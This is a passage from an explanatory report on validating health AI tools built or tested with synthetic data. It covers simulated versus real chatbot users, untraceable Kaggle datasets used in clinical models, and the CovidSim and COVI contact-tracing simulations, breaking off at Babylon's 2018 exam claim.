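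The generators were also better at producing training data than test data. Training predictors of death in eICU on one generator's output lowered their AUC by 0.003, but when predictors trained on real data were tested on that output, their AUC was off by 0.019. The researchers suggest that generators smooth over rare patterns. A tool can adapt to smoother data during training but not once it is finished.

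### Why ordinary confidence intervals are too narrow

The false precision described earlier for disease rates also affects a tool's test scores. Suppose a generator learns from 50 real patients with a disease in one community and produces 5,000 synthetic ones, and a tool detects the disease in 80% of the synthetic patients. The ordinary 95% confidence interval for the tool's sensitivity is 78.9% to 81.1%, but the minimum correction for synthetic data widens it to about 69% to 91%.

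Statisticians have a way to measure the missing uncertainty. Bi and colleagues trace it to a 1993 proposal by Donald Rubin and to rules that Raghunathan and colleagues derived ten years later. The developer releases several synthetic datasets, say M of them, each from a generator whose parameters have been drawn afresh from the range that the real data allow. The analyst calculates the result on every dataset. If B is the variance between the M results and W is the average of their ordinary variances, the variance of the combined result is

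T = (1 + 1/M) × B − W

B includes the noise from drawing a limited number of synthetic records, and subtracting W removes that noise. In the example, suppose 20 datasets of 5,000 patients give sensitivities that average 80%, with a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points. Then B is 0.00325, W is 0.00003 and T is 0.0034. The standard error is 5.8 points, and the interval is again about 11 points on either side.

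Drawing 20 datasets from one fitted generator would not work, because they would all share its errors about the 50 patients. The results would differ by only about half a point, so the analyst would wrongly conclude that the estimate was precise. The rules also require certain assumptions about the generator's and analyst's models. Even an interval of the right width accounts only for random error, so it may miss the true sensitivity if the generator has used the wrong pattern from another community.

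### Simulated users and real ones

A chatbot capable of giving correct health advice can still fail if the user leaves out a symptom or misunderstands the reply. Developers often test such tools on other language models that play the patient. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with real people.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers then asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine themselves in the scenarios. They randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Later they replaced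 the people with a language model and ran 300 simulated conversations.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated users with a chatbot | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people with a chatbot | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot did no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they did worse at naming a relevant condition. Part of the problem was that users left out necessary information, as they did in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. The chatbots also gave inconsistent advice. When two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66–73% of conversations,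 but many users did not then include it in their answer.

Simulated users mostly did not do well in the same scenarios as real people, so correcting for their higher scores would not be enough to make them useful. When the task was to choose an action, a ten-point rise in the simulated score went with a rise of only two to three points among real users, and the relation was clear for just one of the three chatbots. There was no relation when the task was to name conditions. The simulated users were also too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, either all ten of them chose the right action or none did.

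Bean and colleagues collected the human data in 2024, with GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, so the percentages don't describe the chatbots of late 2026. The participants were also only acting out an illness. The finding most likely to last is that scores from tests with simulated users have to be checked against tests with real users. The researchers recommend testing with real users before any public release.

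Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, had seven user simulators attempt the tasks from about 1,000 real conversations on 16 subjects, including general health, mental health and nutrition. Real users wrote about 150 words per conversation. Six of the simulators were general-purpose models told to act as users, and they wrote between 309 and 2,102 words. They tended to give more background and more praise, and most made far fewer language errors. The seventh, a model trained on real users' messages, wrote only 90 words and made about as many errors as real people, but its vocabulary was much less varied. Liu and colleagues conclude that tests with simulated users may be too optimistic, although they measured the conversations and not the resulting scores.

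*PSI-Bench* (2026), a method for evaluating simulated patients with depression, raises the same concern that they cooperate too readily and improve too fast. Clinicians' judgments may not be enough to establish whether the conversations are realistic. *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety test for mental-health chatbots, points out that clinicians know how patients talk in therapy, but people are usually much more direct with a chatbot. It also warns that characters who belong to several minority groups at once are more likely to be stereotyped.

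Simulated users are still a cheap way to find failures early. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes using them to test chatbots that help people in Kenya, South Africa and India decide how urgently they need care. The team based its characters on real conversations and had local staff check them, which is better practice than inventing them. But the real conversations were longer and more varied, and the team says monitoring after release is still necessary. People also disagreed about how to score the results. When a chatbot sent a case of vaginal bleeding to a clinician for review instead of to emergency care, the evaluators counted the urgency as one level too low, while the clinical lead in Kenya called it a miss.

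A trial with real people can leave out communities too. Bean and colleagues matched their participants to the demographics of the UK population, but recruited them through an online platform and required them to speak English. A developer whose tool is meant for people who rarely go online, or who speak another language, has to recruit them another way, such as through clinics and community organisations, and let them use the tool in their own language.

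## Publishing the code, the data and their origin

Most of the checks described so far need the seed data, the generator or the finished tool, and often only the developer has these. Outsiders can then verify only what the developer's releases allow.

### What each release makes possible

| Release | Checks it makes possible | What stays impossible without it |
|---|---|---|
| Seed records | Recalculating fidelity, looking for copied patients | Confirming the developer's fidelity and privacy figures |
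| Description of the seed data | Seeing which people the source covers | Telling a generator's error from a gap in its source |
| Generator or simulator code | Finding errors and undocumented steps | Confirming that the program matches its description |
| Parameters and random seeds | Repeating a run exactly, or with other assumptions | Finding out why a repeated run differs |
| Synthetic records | Looking for impossible patients, comparing communities with a census or survey | Any comparison that the developer did not publish |
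| Trained weights | Testing the same tool on other patients | An independent test of that tool, unless the developer lets outsiders run it |
| Evaluation code and data splits | Recalculating scores, finding leaks | Ruling out a leak between training and test data |
| Results by community | Seeing whom the tool serves badly | Detecting a failure that the average hides |

Hospitals can seldom publish real patient records, so outsiders usually get a description, which should cover where the records came from and how they were prepared. Declerck, Kalra and colleagues, in *Rethinking Trust in Synthetic Health Data*, draw on seven EU-funded projects and point out that extracting hospital records and converting them to a shared format can filter out variables or small groups. Comparing the synthetic data with the prepared records would miss these losses, as it would any other gap in the seed data.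 If the developer publishes the number of people in each community before and after every step, outsiders can see at which steps people dropped out of the data.

A generator's code can reveal steps that change what a good score means. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Reproducible Research in Synthetic EHR Generation*, set out to compare published generators of patients' diagnosis histories. The reference implementation of one of them, PromptEHR, copies half of a real patient's diagnosis codes into the synthetic record. This improves fidelity scores because the output matches real frequencies more closely, but it also means that part of each "synthetic" history comes from a real patient.

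Publishing code doesn't guarantee that anyone else can use it. Jiang and colleagues found that CorGAN's network was fixed at 1,071 diagnosis categories. A later version of MedGAN could no longer count repeated diagnoses, as the original could. PromptEHR depended on an old release of an evaluation library and broke with newer ones. Only one existing model, HALO, ran reliably with small changes. Jiang and colleagues do not claim that the other programs failed when first released, and the problem is mostly that code ages. Developers can slow this by recording the version of every library and including a small example with its expected output.

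CorGAN's fixed size also hid a weakness with rare diagnosis codes. The full US coding system in these records has 6,955 diagnosis codes, but researchers often shorten them to 1,071 categories, which merges uncomplicated diabetes with diabetes that has damaged the kidneys. When Jiang and colleagues used the full codes, every generator did much worse on the rarest ones. They also replaced PromptEHR's copying step with their own method, so their PromptEHR scores are for a modified version. Anyone citing such a comparison should say which version it tested.

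For a simulator, the parameters matter as much as the code. The COVI simulator never gives COVID-19 patients aches, and readers can see this only because its researchers published their symptom tables. The developer should also release the random seed, which is the number that starts a program's sequence of random draws and is unrelated to seed data. An outsider who uses the same code, settings and random seed should get the same output. Results from many random seeds should be reported too, so that readers can tell whether the published run was a lucky one. However, a developer who uses differential privacy must keep the random seed for the privacy noise secret, because someone who knew it could reproduce the noise and subtract it.

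Releases often leave out how the developer divided the data. *Leakage-Resistant Evaluation of Gait Mat and Multisensor Biomechanical Features* audited a public dataset for detecting knee arthritis from the way people walk. The provider's code relied on a folder of test data that the public release didn't contain. The provider had also used the public validation data to choose the trained weights, so anyone who ran the weights on those data would get an inflated score and could mistake it for the result of an independent test. The audit also found one recording from a pressure-sensing insole filed under both "arthritis" and "no arthritis".

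Even complete files may not be enough to rule out a leak between training and test sets. *Code-Free AutoML for Binary Classification of Fractured and Non-fractured Bone Radiographs* used public X-rays without patient identifiers. Its researchers could remove duplicate images, but could not check whether different X-rays of the same patient appeared in both sets. A made-up patient number on each image would have made that check possible.

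### Two datasets that nobody could trace

Kaggle, a website owned by Google, lets anyone upload a dataset for others to practise on. It hosts more than 550,000 of them. Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student in Australia, was looking there for data to build clinical prediction models and could not find out where some of the datasets came from.

Gibson, White and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, examined two popular datasets, on stroke and diabetes. They used nine items on the origin of data from TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for reporting prediction models. Neither dataset came with any information on when, where, why or how it was collected. The lead researchers' university, QUT (2026), reports a score of zero out of nine.

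Quick checks of the files had already revealed thousands of duplicated patient observations and suspiciously few missing values, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*.

How suspicious duplicates are depends on how detailed the records are. If a dataset has N patients and each of K combinations of values is equally likely, the expected number of matching pairs is about

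N² / (2K)

If 100,000 patients are spread across 10 billion equally likely combinations of values, the expected number of pairs that match by chance is 0.5, so thousands of duplicates would be very strange. With 10 million combinations, the expected number is 500. Real values cluster, which raises the number further. A validator should therefore work out how many matches to expect before calling duplicates an error.

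Missing values are also evidence of a file's origin. If a file has five routine measurements, each independently missing for 5% of patients, about 23% of patients will lack at least one. In a file of 50,000 patients, that is more than 11,000. A nearly complete file suggests either that the records are not real or that someone deleted or filled in the incomplete ones, and whoever publishes the file should document which.

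Data can also be checked against medical knowledge. Blood glucose and HbA1c, which reflects average glucose over about three months, should rise and fall together. The doctor who co-hosts the podcast Code & Cure notes in an episode on the study, *If You Cannot Trace The Data, Do Not Trust The Model*, that this association was unexpectedly weak in the diabetes data. Plotting the two columns to check this would take a few minutes.

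Researchers used the data anyway. Gibson and colleagues found 125 published prediction-model studies built on the two datasets (their preprint counted 124). The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* adds that the studies came from 32 countries, and that 67% of the stroke articles and 80% of the diabetes articles made practical recommendations. Another 11 models had become computer or phone tools, and two stroke-risk calculators were still online.

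There was evidence that three models were used in clinical practice, and a medical device patent cited one model. The evidence of clinical use seems to consist of the researchers' own statements. According to Retraction Watch, one team wrote that a hospital in Indonesia would use its model, another claimed a successful stroke diagnosis, and a third said it was deploying its model in a local heart clinic. It is not known how many patients these models affected or whether any were harmed.

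Several papers did name a source for the stroke data, but they contradict each other. The sources they named include clinics in Bangladesh, clinical volunteers and health records from the consulting firm McKinsey. Adrian Barnett, one of the study's researchers, told Retraction Watch that most of these papers were "clearly lying". Some may have repeated another paper's guess, but they still presented it as fact.

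Researchers often pointed to a dataset's popularity instead of documenting its origin. When Gibson and Barnett questioned one paper, one of its researchers replied by citing 25 other articles that had used the same data. The journal retracted the paper in April 2026 because the researchers could not show where the data came from. Sahriar, Mauya and colleagues state in *Unlocking stroke prediction* that they needed no ethical approval because the Kaggle stroke dataset is "well-known". Their data statement names the Pima Indians diabetes dataset but links to the stroke data.

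Repeated use of a dataset doesn't establish where the data came from or add independent evidence. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a systematic review, recorded which studies had reused the same public data so readers would not mistake them for independent replications. Reviews that don't do this can make weak data look respectable. The models built on the two Kaggle datasets appear in 86 review articles, which Barnett describes as having "a kind of laundering effect", since few readers go back to the source.

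By July 2026, journals had retracted seven of the articles (about 6%), according to QUT. Publishers were still investigating others. Gibson and colleagues want journals and repositories to require information on the origin of data, and want Kaggle to remove both datasets.

Kaggle's spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the site relies on users to describe their own data and that neither dataset broke its rules. The spokesperson called synthetic data on the site "entirely legitimate" but said such datasets were for benchmarking and development, not medical decisions. This is a reasonable defence of hosting practice data, but stating a dataset's purpose failed as a safeguard. Researchers used one of the two datasets for clinical models even though it already carried a notice that it was for education only.

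### Unknown origin is not the same as synthetic

The Medical Republic describes the affair as a "synthetic data issue". Gibson and colleagues make the narrower claim that nobody can verify that the data are authentic. The files may be synthetic, real but badly processed, or a mixture.

The warning signs don't prove that the data are synthetic. Duplicates can come from a faulty generator, but also from merging two copies of a hospital's records. The weak link between glucose and HbA1c is harder to explain by ordinary cleaning, and a program that drew each column separately would produce it, but this is only grounds for suspicion. Proof would require a credible statement from whoever made the file or, better, a program that reproduces it.

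Data of unknown origin are worse for a validator than data openly labelled synthetic, because there is nobody to ask how the records were made and no way to choose the right comparison. In *A synthetic dataset for the exploration of survival and classification models*, Burns, Richardson and Driessens (2024) published a dataset for predicting heart attack or stroke within ten years. The title identifies the data as synthetic, and a data note accompanies them. A validator can therefore ask these researchers how they made the records and compare them with suitable real ones.

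Researchers who can't trace the origin of their data can still disclose that. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* used 1,000 public records and states that it is unclear from the documentation whether they are real, partly synthetic or fully synthetic. The team therefore treats them as a benchmark for methods, which limits the paper to claims about how algorithms behave on this dataset, not about patients.

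### CovidSim after its code became public

The best-known example of outsiders examining a health simulator dates from 2020. In March of that year, researchers at Imperial College London used an agent-based model, later named CovidSim, to project about 510,000 deaths from COVID-19 in Great Britain if nobody acted to slow the disease. The projections influenced the British government's decision to impose a lockdown, but outsiders could not inspect the code. The team released a cleaned-up version that spring, after much criticism. (Critics of COVI asked for its code too.)

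Stephen Eglen, a neuroscientist at the University of Cambridge, ran the public version with the settings from the March report. Most of his figures were within about 5% of the published ones. This countered the suspicion that the numbers were irreproducible, but it didn't show that the forecast was right. Other users found that, in some modes, the same random seeds gave different results. This may not matter much for an average over many runs, but it makes errors in the code harder to find.

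A year later, Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021) published a more informative study, *The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code*, in which they varied the simulator's inputs. They found that the results were most sensitive to 19 of its 940 parameters, and that uncertainty about these inputs grew by up to 300% in the predictions. They also found that the simulator described later real data poorly. They concluded that uncertainty about its parameters was only part of the problem, because its structure and the scenarios people fed into it were uncertain too.

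Eglen needed the code and the original settings, while Edeling and colleagues also needed plausible ranges for the parameters and real data from after the forecast. A developer who releases a simulator should therefore publish the value used for each important parameter, along with its range and source. When a simulator has 940 parameters, an outsider can't reconstruct these details from a paper.

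### How often researchers release enough

Few studies of synthetic health data provide enough material for others to repeat them. *Critical Challenges and Guidelines in Evaluating Synthetic Tabular Data*, a systematic review of 134 studies, counts a study as reproducible if it used public data and published its source code. Only 24.56% met both conditions. About 65% used public real-world data, but only 25.5% linked to their code.

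Some of the percentages don't match whole numbers of studies out of 134. For example, 24.56% fits 14 of 57 or 28 of 114, so the reviewers may have counted a smaller set. The definition is also generous, since it requires only that the materials exist. Jiang and colleagues found that public code may need a lot of repair before it runs.

Other medical AI research has similar gaps. *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence for Precision Critical Care* found public code for 34 of 86 studies. Of the 30 oesophageal cancer studies in *Machine learning applications in predicting pharmacological treatment outcomes and responses*, 40% shared their full datasets and 23% shared their code. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* found that some reports did not make clear which variables the final model used. Information on communities is even rarer. One of the 36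 studies in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments* discussed health inequalities between social groups in its background and aims.

### Privacy, secrecy and misuse

Developers have serious reasons not to release everything. The strongest is privacy, because synthetic data may not fully protect the people in the seed data.

EU law doesn't treat synthetic data as automatically anonymous. In *Navigating the Grey Zone*, an interview published in April 2026 by the European research project SYNTHIA, Vibeke Binz Vallevik and Serena Elizabeth Marshall explain that whether the data are anonymous depends on who holds them and what else the holder can look up. The test is whether someone is reasonably likely to re-identify a person, given the information available to them, their motive, and the time and skill it would take. The same file can therefore be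 anonymous when a university holds it but not when the hospital that supplied the seed data does. A developer who puts a file on a public website has to consider more possible attackers than one who sends it to a single research group.

Developers often support a privacy claim by showing that no synthetic record is too close to a real one. *A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data* (2025) advises against such similarity measures because they have no precise interpretation. Comparing distances, as described earlier, can warn of copying, but a good result isn't proof of privacy. The paper recommends measuring two kinds of disclosure instead. Membership disclosure means learning that a person was in the seed data, which reveals their diagnosis if the data came from an HIV clinic. Attribute disclosure means inferring something about a person that an attacker did not know. The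 advice also applies to data made with differential privacy, unless the privacy budget is close to zero.

Results by community can identify people too. If a table shows one patient over 90 in a remote settlement, whose cancer the tool missed, the neighbours may know who it was. The developer can instead give the number of patients as "fewer than 10" and withhold the score. Readers can still see that nobody has tested the tool properly on that community.

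Secure access solves much of the privacy problem. In a trusted research environment, approved researchers analyse records on the data holder's computers and take away only results that staff have checked. An outside team can recalculate fidelity there, look for synthetic records that copy real patients, and test the tool on real records. Approval can take months, and the arrangement works only if the data holder approves critics as well as collaborators.

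Another reason companies withhold code and weights is that competitors could copy them. This objection has some merit, because a company that can't protect its work may not do it. But it hardly applies to disclosing the origin of the data or the results by community. Knowing that a tool misses four in ten patients from one community would not help a competitor build a better tool. A company can also let a hospital run the finished tool on the hospital's patients without handing over the weights.

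In a third-party audit, an auditor signs a confidentiality agreement, examines the code and data, and publishes a report. Readers depend on the auditor's skill and independence, though the developer usually pays for the audit. The report is more useful if it lists what the auditor could and couldn't inspect, and if the developer agreed in advance to its publication, whatever the findings.

A written summary of the data is the easiest option but also the weakest, because it cannot reveal mistakes that its writer overlooked. It would still have helped with the two Kaggle datasets, which had almost no documentation.

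Released data can also be misused, as the Kaggle datasets were, and researchers already produce large numbers of formulaic papers from open health data. Dominy (2026) argues that the answer is better governance, since open collections can be extremely useful for diagnosing rare conditions. Good governance includes routine record-keeping. *Copycats* (2024) examined 30 popular datasets on community platforms, ten of them medical, and found vague licences, duplicates, missing descriptions and no permanent identifiers. *The Venus score for the assessment of the quality and trustworthiness* notes that the repositories Figshare and Zenodo can give a dataset a DOI, a permanent identifier that later papers can cite. Because people copy files without their web pages, a synthetic dataset should also be labelled inside the file, for instance with a column that contains the word "synthetic" in every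 row.

### What guidelines and laws ask for

Most current rules ask developers to describe their data and code, not to publish them.

TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline published in April 2024, applies to papers on clinical prediction models. Researchers who follow it report the source, dates and setting of their data and state whether the data and code are available. They can comply without sharing either, as long as they say so. The guideline is binding only where journals require it, which is why Gibson and colleagues want journals to do so.

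STANDING Together, an international project on bias in health data, published 29 voluntary recommendations in December 2024. It recommends that people who create datasets record which groups the data include, which groups are missing and how staff assigned people to groups. It also recommends that people who use datasets look for differences in performance between groups.

The UK has a framework specifically for synthetic data, called VSTAR (valuable, safe, transparent, accessible and representative). Hotchkiss, Squires and colleagues (2026) report in *The UK Synthetic Data Community Group* that more than 140 people from over 35 organisations, including members of the public, contributed to it. VSTAR is guidance, not law, and its main audience is trusted research environments and other organisations that hold data.

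The US, UK and Canadian device regulators jointly published principles for good machine-learning practice in 2021 and for transparency in 2024. They call for data that represent the intended patients, test data independent of the training data, and clear information about a device's limits. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 gives more detail on how manufacturers should describe their data when they apply to sell a device. Most of that description goes to the agency, so a regulator may know a good deal about a tool's data that patients and outside researchers do not.

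Article 10 of the EU AI Act is the most demanding of these texts, and the only one written as a general legal duty on training data. For high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices, developers must document where the data came from and how they prepared them, examine them for bias, and identify gaps. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used, taking account of the place and setting. The article also mentions synthetic data. A developer may use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. Generators often distort small communities, so developers will often have good grounds for saying that synthetic data would not be adequate.

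Article 10 does not require public release either. The documentation is for authorities and the bodies that certify devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to August 2028 at the latest, and in December it proposed changing how the Act covers medical devices. Manufacturers should check the date in the current consolidated text, because older summaries may be out of date.

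### A disclosure list

A developer can use this list when preparing a release, and a validator can use it to request what is missing.

1. The dated statement of whom the tool is for, with every later change.
2. The status of each file: real, synthetic, partly synthetic or unknown. The label should be inside the file.
3. For the seed data, who collected them, when, where, why and with what ethical approval, plus the number of people from each community before and after each preparation step.
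4. The exact version of the generator or simulator, its libraries, and a small example with the expected output.
5. Every parameter with its source and plausible range, the random seeds (except those for privacy noise), and the spread of results over repeated runs.
6. The synthetic records, with a permanent identifier, a licence, a list of known faults and a log of changes.
7. Which records the developer used to fit the generator, train the tool, tune it and test it, with a made-up patient number that links records of the same person.
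8. The tool's weights, or a way for outsiders to run the same version on their own patients.
9. The evaluation code, the pass marks set in advance, and all the scores, including the failures.
10. For each community, the number of real people tested, how many had the condition, and the results with their confidence intervals, or a statement that there were too few people to tell.
11. The measured risks of membership and attribute disclosure, including what the developer assumed an attacker would know.
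12. Anything withheld, the reason, the name of any outside body that has examined it, and how a researcher can apply for access.

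## Judging an efficacy claim that rests on simulation

The public never used COVI, so every estimate of how many infections it would have prevented comes from simulations. Critics questioned the app before they could examine the simulator, and the later release of the simulator's code resolved only some of their questions.

### The dispute over COVI

On 18 May 2020, Mila published plans for an app that would estimate each user's risk from symptoms, medical conditions and encounters with other users, and adjust its advice accordingly (Bengio, Deleu and colleagues, 2020, *COVI White Paper*). The first version would use a predictor trained only on simulated people. Users could then volunteer their data to improve the predictor and the simulator, so the predictor would not have been tested on real people until the app was in use.

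The evidence for a benefit was a preliminary simulation of 1,000 people, 60% of whom used the app. It estimated the reproduction number R, the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. Bengio and colleagues showed the results as curves and concluded that machine learning could "very substantially reduce" R, but gave no figure for the reduction. They promised the code in a later report.

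The federal government had rejected the app by 4 June. Patriquin (2020), in *Federal government rules out adoption of Mila Institute’s COVID-19 contact-tracing app*, cites an unnamed source who said the government was uneasy about how much personal data the app would collect. The Logic's *Federal, Ontario governments to launch contact-tracing app in July* also gives privacy as part of the reason. The reported objection was to collecting real data, so the refusal is not evidence that the simulation was wrong. The team would have needed some of those data to check how well the predictor worked in different communities.

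On 9 June the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit research group, published a response to the white paper, asking whether the project represented all communities, where the code and data were, and whether anyone had tested how users would respond to the advice. Its press release, *Analysis of COVI, Mila's Contact Tracing Application* (2020), called the proposal "too vague" about effectiveness and privacy. The response appeared five days after the news of the refusal, so it is unlikely to have caused that decision.

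In the white paper, Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that the groups most affected by COVID-19 were the least likely to be able to use the app. They planned versions in Indigenous languages and wanted members of marginalised communities to help govern the project, but these plans concerned the app's design and management, not the simulated people used to train its predictor. The team intended to study users' reactions to the app's advice through surveys and tests inside the app, mostly after launch.

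In an addendum dated 14 July, the team announced that it would not release COVI to the public, to avoid competing with the app the government had chosen. The team still planned to publish its code and models for researchers and other governments. Canada launched the other app, COVID Alert, on 31 July. That autumn the COVI team published two papers, one on the simulator and one on the predictor, with links to the code.

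| Question | What the release answered | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the code and data? | Outsiders can read the code and generate training data themselves | How the simulated data compare with data from real users |
| Are all communities represented? | Outsiders can see which attributes the agents have | Whether the predictor works for groups the simulator doesn't distinguish |
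| Will users follow the advice? | Outsiders can see the assumed behaviour and change it | How real users would behave |
| Does the app reduce infections? | Outsiders can rerun the simulated comparisons | Whether it would do so among real people |

The release therefore resolved most of the objection about code. It also made it much easier to check whether the agents represented different communities. They largely did not, since they have no recorded ethnicity, income or language. The question about obedience remained open because Gupta and colleagues had no research on user behaviour to draw on.

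### The simulated results

*Predicting Infectiousness for Proactive Contact Tracing* reports the main results for the learned predictors. The team simulated 3,000 agents for 50 days, with 60% of them using the app, and repeated the simulation with 12 random seeds. They compared two neural networks with ordinary digital tracing, where all recent contacts of anyone who tests positive are asked to quarantine.

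| Method | Advantage in R over no tracing |
|---|---|
| Ordinary tracing | 12% |
| Set transformer (learned predictor) | 25% |
| Deep sets (learned predictor) | 31% |

An app could reduce R simply by telling everyone to stay at home, so the team compared the methods at the same average number of contacts per day. The simulator paper defines the advantage as follows. Let x be the number of daily contacts at which a method brings R to exactly 1. Then

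advantage = R without tracing at x − 1

If the predictor paper uses the same definition, an advantage of 31% means R would be 1.31 without tracing and 1 with the app. After five rounds of infection, an R of 1.31 produces almost four times as many new cases per round as at the start, while an R of 1 keeps the number constant. The "no tracing" scenario already included some social distancing, so the advantage is in addition to that distancing's effect.

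The 12 random seeds show only how much the results vary by chance within the simulator. The comparison also favours the learned predictors. The team trained them on the same simulator, so they could exploit its errors, such as the missing aches, while ordinary tracing uses only test results. Some of the gap between 12% and 31% may therefore come from patterns that don't exist in real people.

Gupta and colleagues had also tried to estimate the health benefit of an earlier, rule-based version of the app. In ten simulations of 3,000 agents, the app saved an average of 58 years of healthy life compared with no tracing, while ordinary tracing saved 10. They describe the app as saving almost six times as many years, but the standard error for ordinary tracing was 7 years. Its 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about −4 to 24 years, and the true ratio could be very different from six.

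The predictor paper concludes that all the tracing methods "reduce spread of the disease and thus save lives", even when few people use the app. The evidence for a benefit at low adoption is weaker in the simulator paper, where results for both the rule-based and ordinary methods were close to those with no tracing. Gupta and colleagues argue that tracing must still save some lives "by continuity", since it does so at higher adoption. This is plausible, but they inferred the effect and did not measure it, even in the simulator.

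Gupta, Maharaj and colleagues (2023), in *Proactive Contact Tracing*, later published a larger study in a journal. It tested the rule-based method, not the neural networks, so it doesn't confirm the 25% and 31% figures. The researchers chose rules because doctors and health officials can understand them and old phones can run them quickly. They simulated 10,000 agents for 75 days, starting with 40 infections, and compared the app with ordinary tracing and with quarantining the households of people who tested positive. (The paper gives the number of simulations per setting as 50 in one place and 60 in another.)

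The rule-based method achieved a better balance between infections and social contact than ordinary tracing at every adoption level tested, from 20% to 60%. At 30% adoption, however, it reduced infections without reducing the number of people in quarantine. The results also depended heavily on user behaviour, for which the researchers chose optimistic default values.

| Setting | Range tested | Default |
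|---|---|---|
| Population using the app | 20–60% | 60% and 30%, reported separately |
| Users who follow the advice on a given day | 36–98% | 98% |
| Chance that a user reports symptoms | 20–80% | 80% |

The defaults for following advice and reporting symptoms are the highest values tested. The paper reports that changing how many users followed the advice had a "drastic impact" on performance. At each of the two adoption rates, the researchers varied one setting at a time, so they did not test the case where users both ignore advice and fail to report symptoms. That combination seems likely in a community that distrusts the app. They acknowledge that adoption may differ between communities and that this could lead to unequal health and economic outcomes.

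### What low adoption does to a community

A contact-tracing app records a meeting only if both people use it. If a share a of the population uses the app, and users and non-users mix at random, then

share of contacts recorded = a × a = a²

With 60% adoption, the app records 36% of contacts. In a community with 30% adoption, it records only 9% of contacts between members, so halving adoption cuts the share of recorded contacts to a quarter.

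Contacts with people outside the community help a little. Suppose the community makes up 10% of the population, and adoption is 60% overall. Adoption among everyone else must then be about 63%, so the app records 19% of meetings between members of the community and outsiders (0.30 × 0.63). If members have 80% of their contacts with each other, the app records

0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × 19% = 11%

of all their contacts, compared with about 36% for the whole population if everyone mixed at random. Even a member who installs the app gets little protection, because it misses 70% of that person's contacts within the community.

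A simulation can miss the effects of uneven adoption if it distributes the app unrealistically. Gupta and colleagues assigned it by age and smartphone ownership, so no neighbourhood or language group had unusually low adoption. The 60% adoption rate was also ambitious. According to the predictor paper, about 15% of Canadians had no smartphone, so 60% of the population would be about 71% of smartphone owners.

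Actual adoption in Canada was much lower. Health Canada (2022) reports more than 6.9 million downloads of COVID Alert by the time it closed the app in June 2022. That is 18% of Canada's population of about 38 million, which would cover about 3% of contacts if everyone who downloaded the app had kept using it. The Logic reports that Alberta's separate app reached 4.3% of the province's population in its first three weeks, which corresponds to about 0.2% of contacts.

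The square rule is approximate because families and friends often make the same choice about an app, which raises the share of contacts it records among them. But recording a contact is only the first step. Someone then has to enter a test result or symptoms, the phones have to exchange a warning, and the recipient has to act on it.

### What deployed apps achieved

In *Individual level analysis of digital proximity tracing for COVID-19 in Belgium*, Geenen, Raymenants and colleagues followed these steps among university students in Leuven between October 2021 and January 2022. Contact tracers asked infected students and their contacts whether they used Belgium's app and whether it had sent or received a warning.

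Only 4.3% of exposed contacts received a warning from the app. About 46% of the infected students used the app, and 48% of the infected users whom tracers interviewed about it had triggered warnings after a positive test. About 39% of the contacts who came for a test used the app. Multiplying these three percentages gives 9%, about twice the share who received a warning, so phones failing to detect an encounter, or some other fault, may have prevented about half of the remaining warnings.

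The app's warnings reached contacts an average of 1.2 days after the infected person's test result. Of the students tested because of an app warning, 5.0% were infected, compared with 9.8% of manually traced contacts who didn't use the app. Manual tracing found about ten times as many cases as the app. These results come from students at one university, where manual tracing was well organised, so the app may have mattered more elsewhere.

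The evidence from England and Wales is more favourable. In *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (2021), Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues studied the app's first three months, when about 28% of the population used it regularly. They estimated the number of cases it prevented in two ways. One calculation combined the number of warnings, the chance that a warned person was infected, and assumptions about how well people quarantined, and gave 284,000 cases. The other compared areas that were similar apart from how many people used the app, and gave 594,000. Geenen and colleagues summarise the plausible reduction in cases as 5–33%.

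A range that wide shows how much the estimate depends on assumptions. In the comparison between areas, people in places with high adoption may also have been more careful in other ways. A later analysis by Kendall and colleagues estimated that the app prevented about a million cases and 9,600 deaths in its first year. By the square rule, 28% adoption covers only 8% of contacts, so these studies support the COVI team's view that an app can help when most people don't use it, but they don't show that every community benefited equally.

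None of these studies tested COVI's method. The apps sent warnings after a positive test, while COVI would have sent graded warnings as soon as a user's estimated risk rose. It might therefore have avoided some of the delay seen in Leuven. But COVI would still have depended on people installing it, entering their symptoms and following its advice. It would also have used Bluetooth to detect encounters. In an Australian study that Geenen and colleagues cite, only 39% of the contacts recorded by a Bluetooth app met the definition of a close contact, and many of the others had been in the same building but a different room. Gupta and colleagues concede that their assumptions about Bluetooth may be unrealistic.

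### Babylon's written patients

Babylon, a British company that offered medical consultations by phone, made a bolder claim from simpler simulated evidence. In June 2018 it announced that its diagnostic software had scored 81% on questions like those in the exam British doctors take to become general practitioners. The average pass mark over the previous five years was 72%. The Royal College of General Practitioners, which sets the exam, objected that the questions came from revision materials and might not represent the real test.

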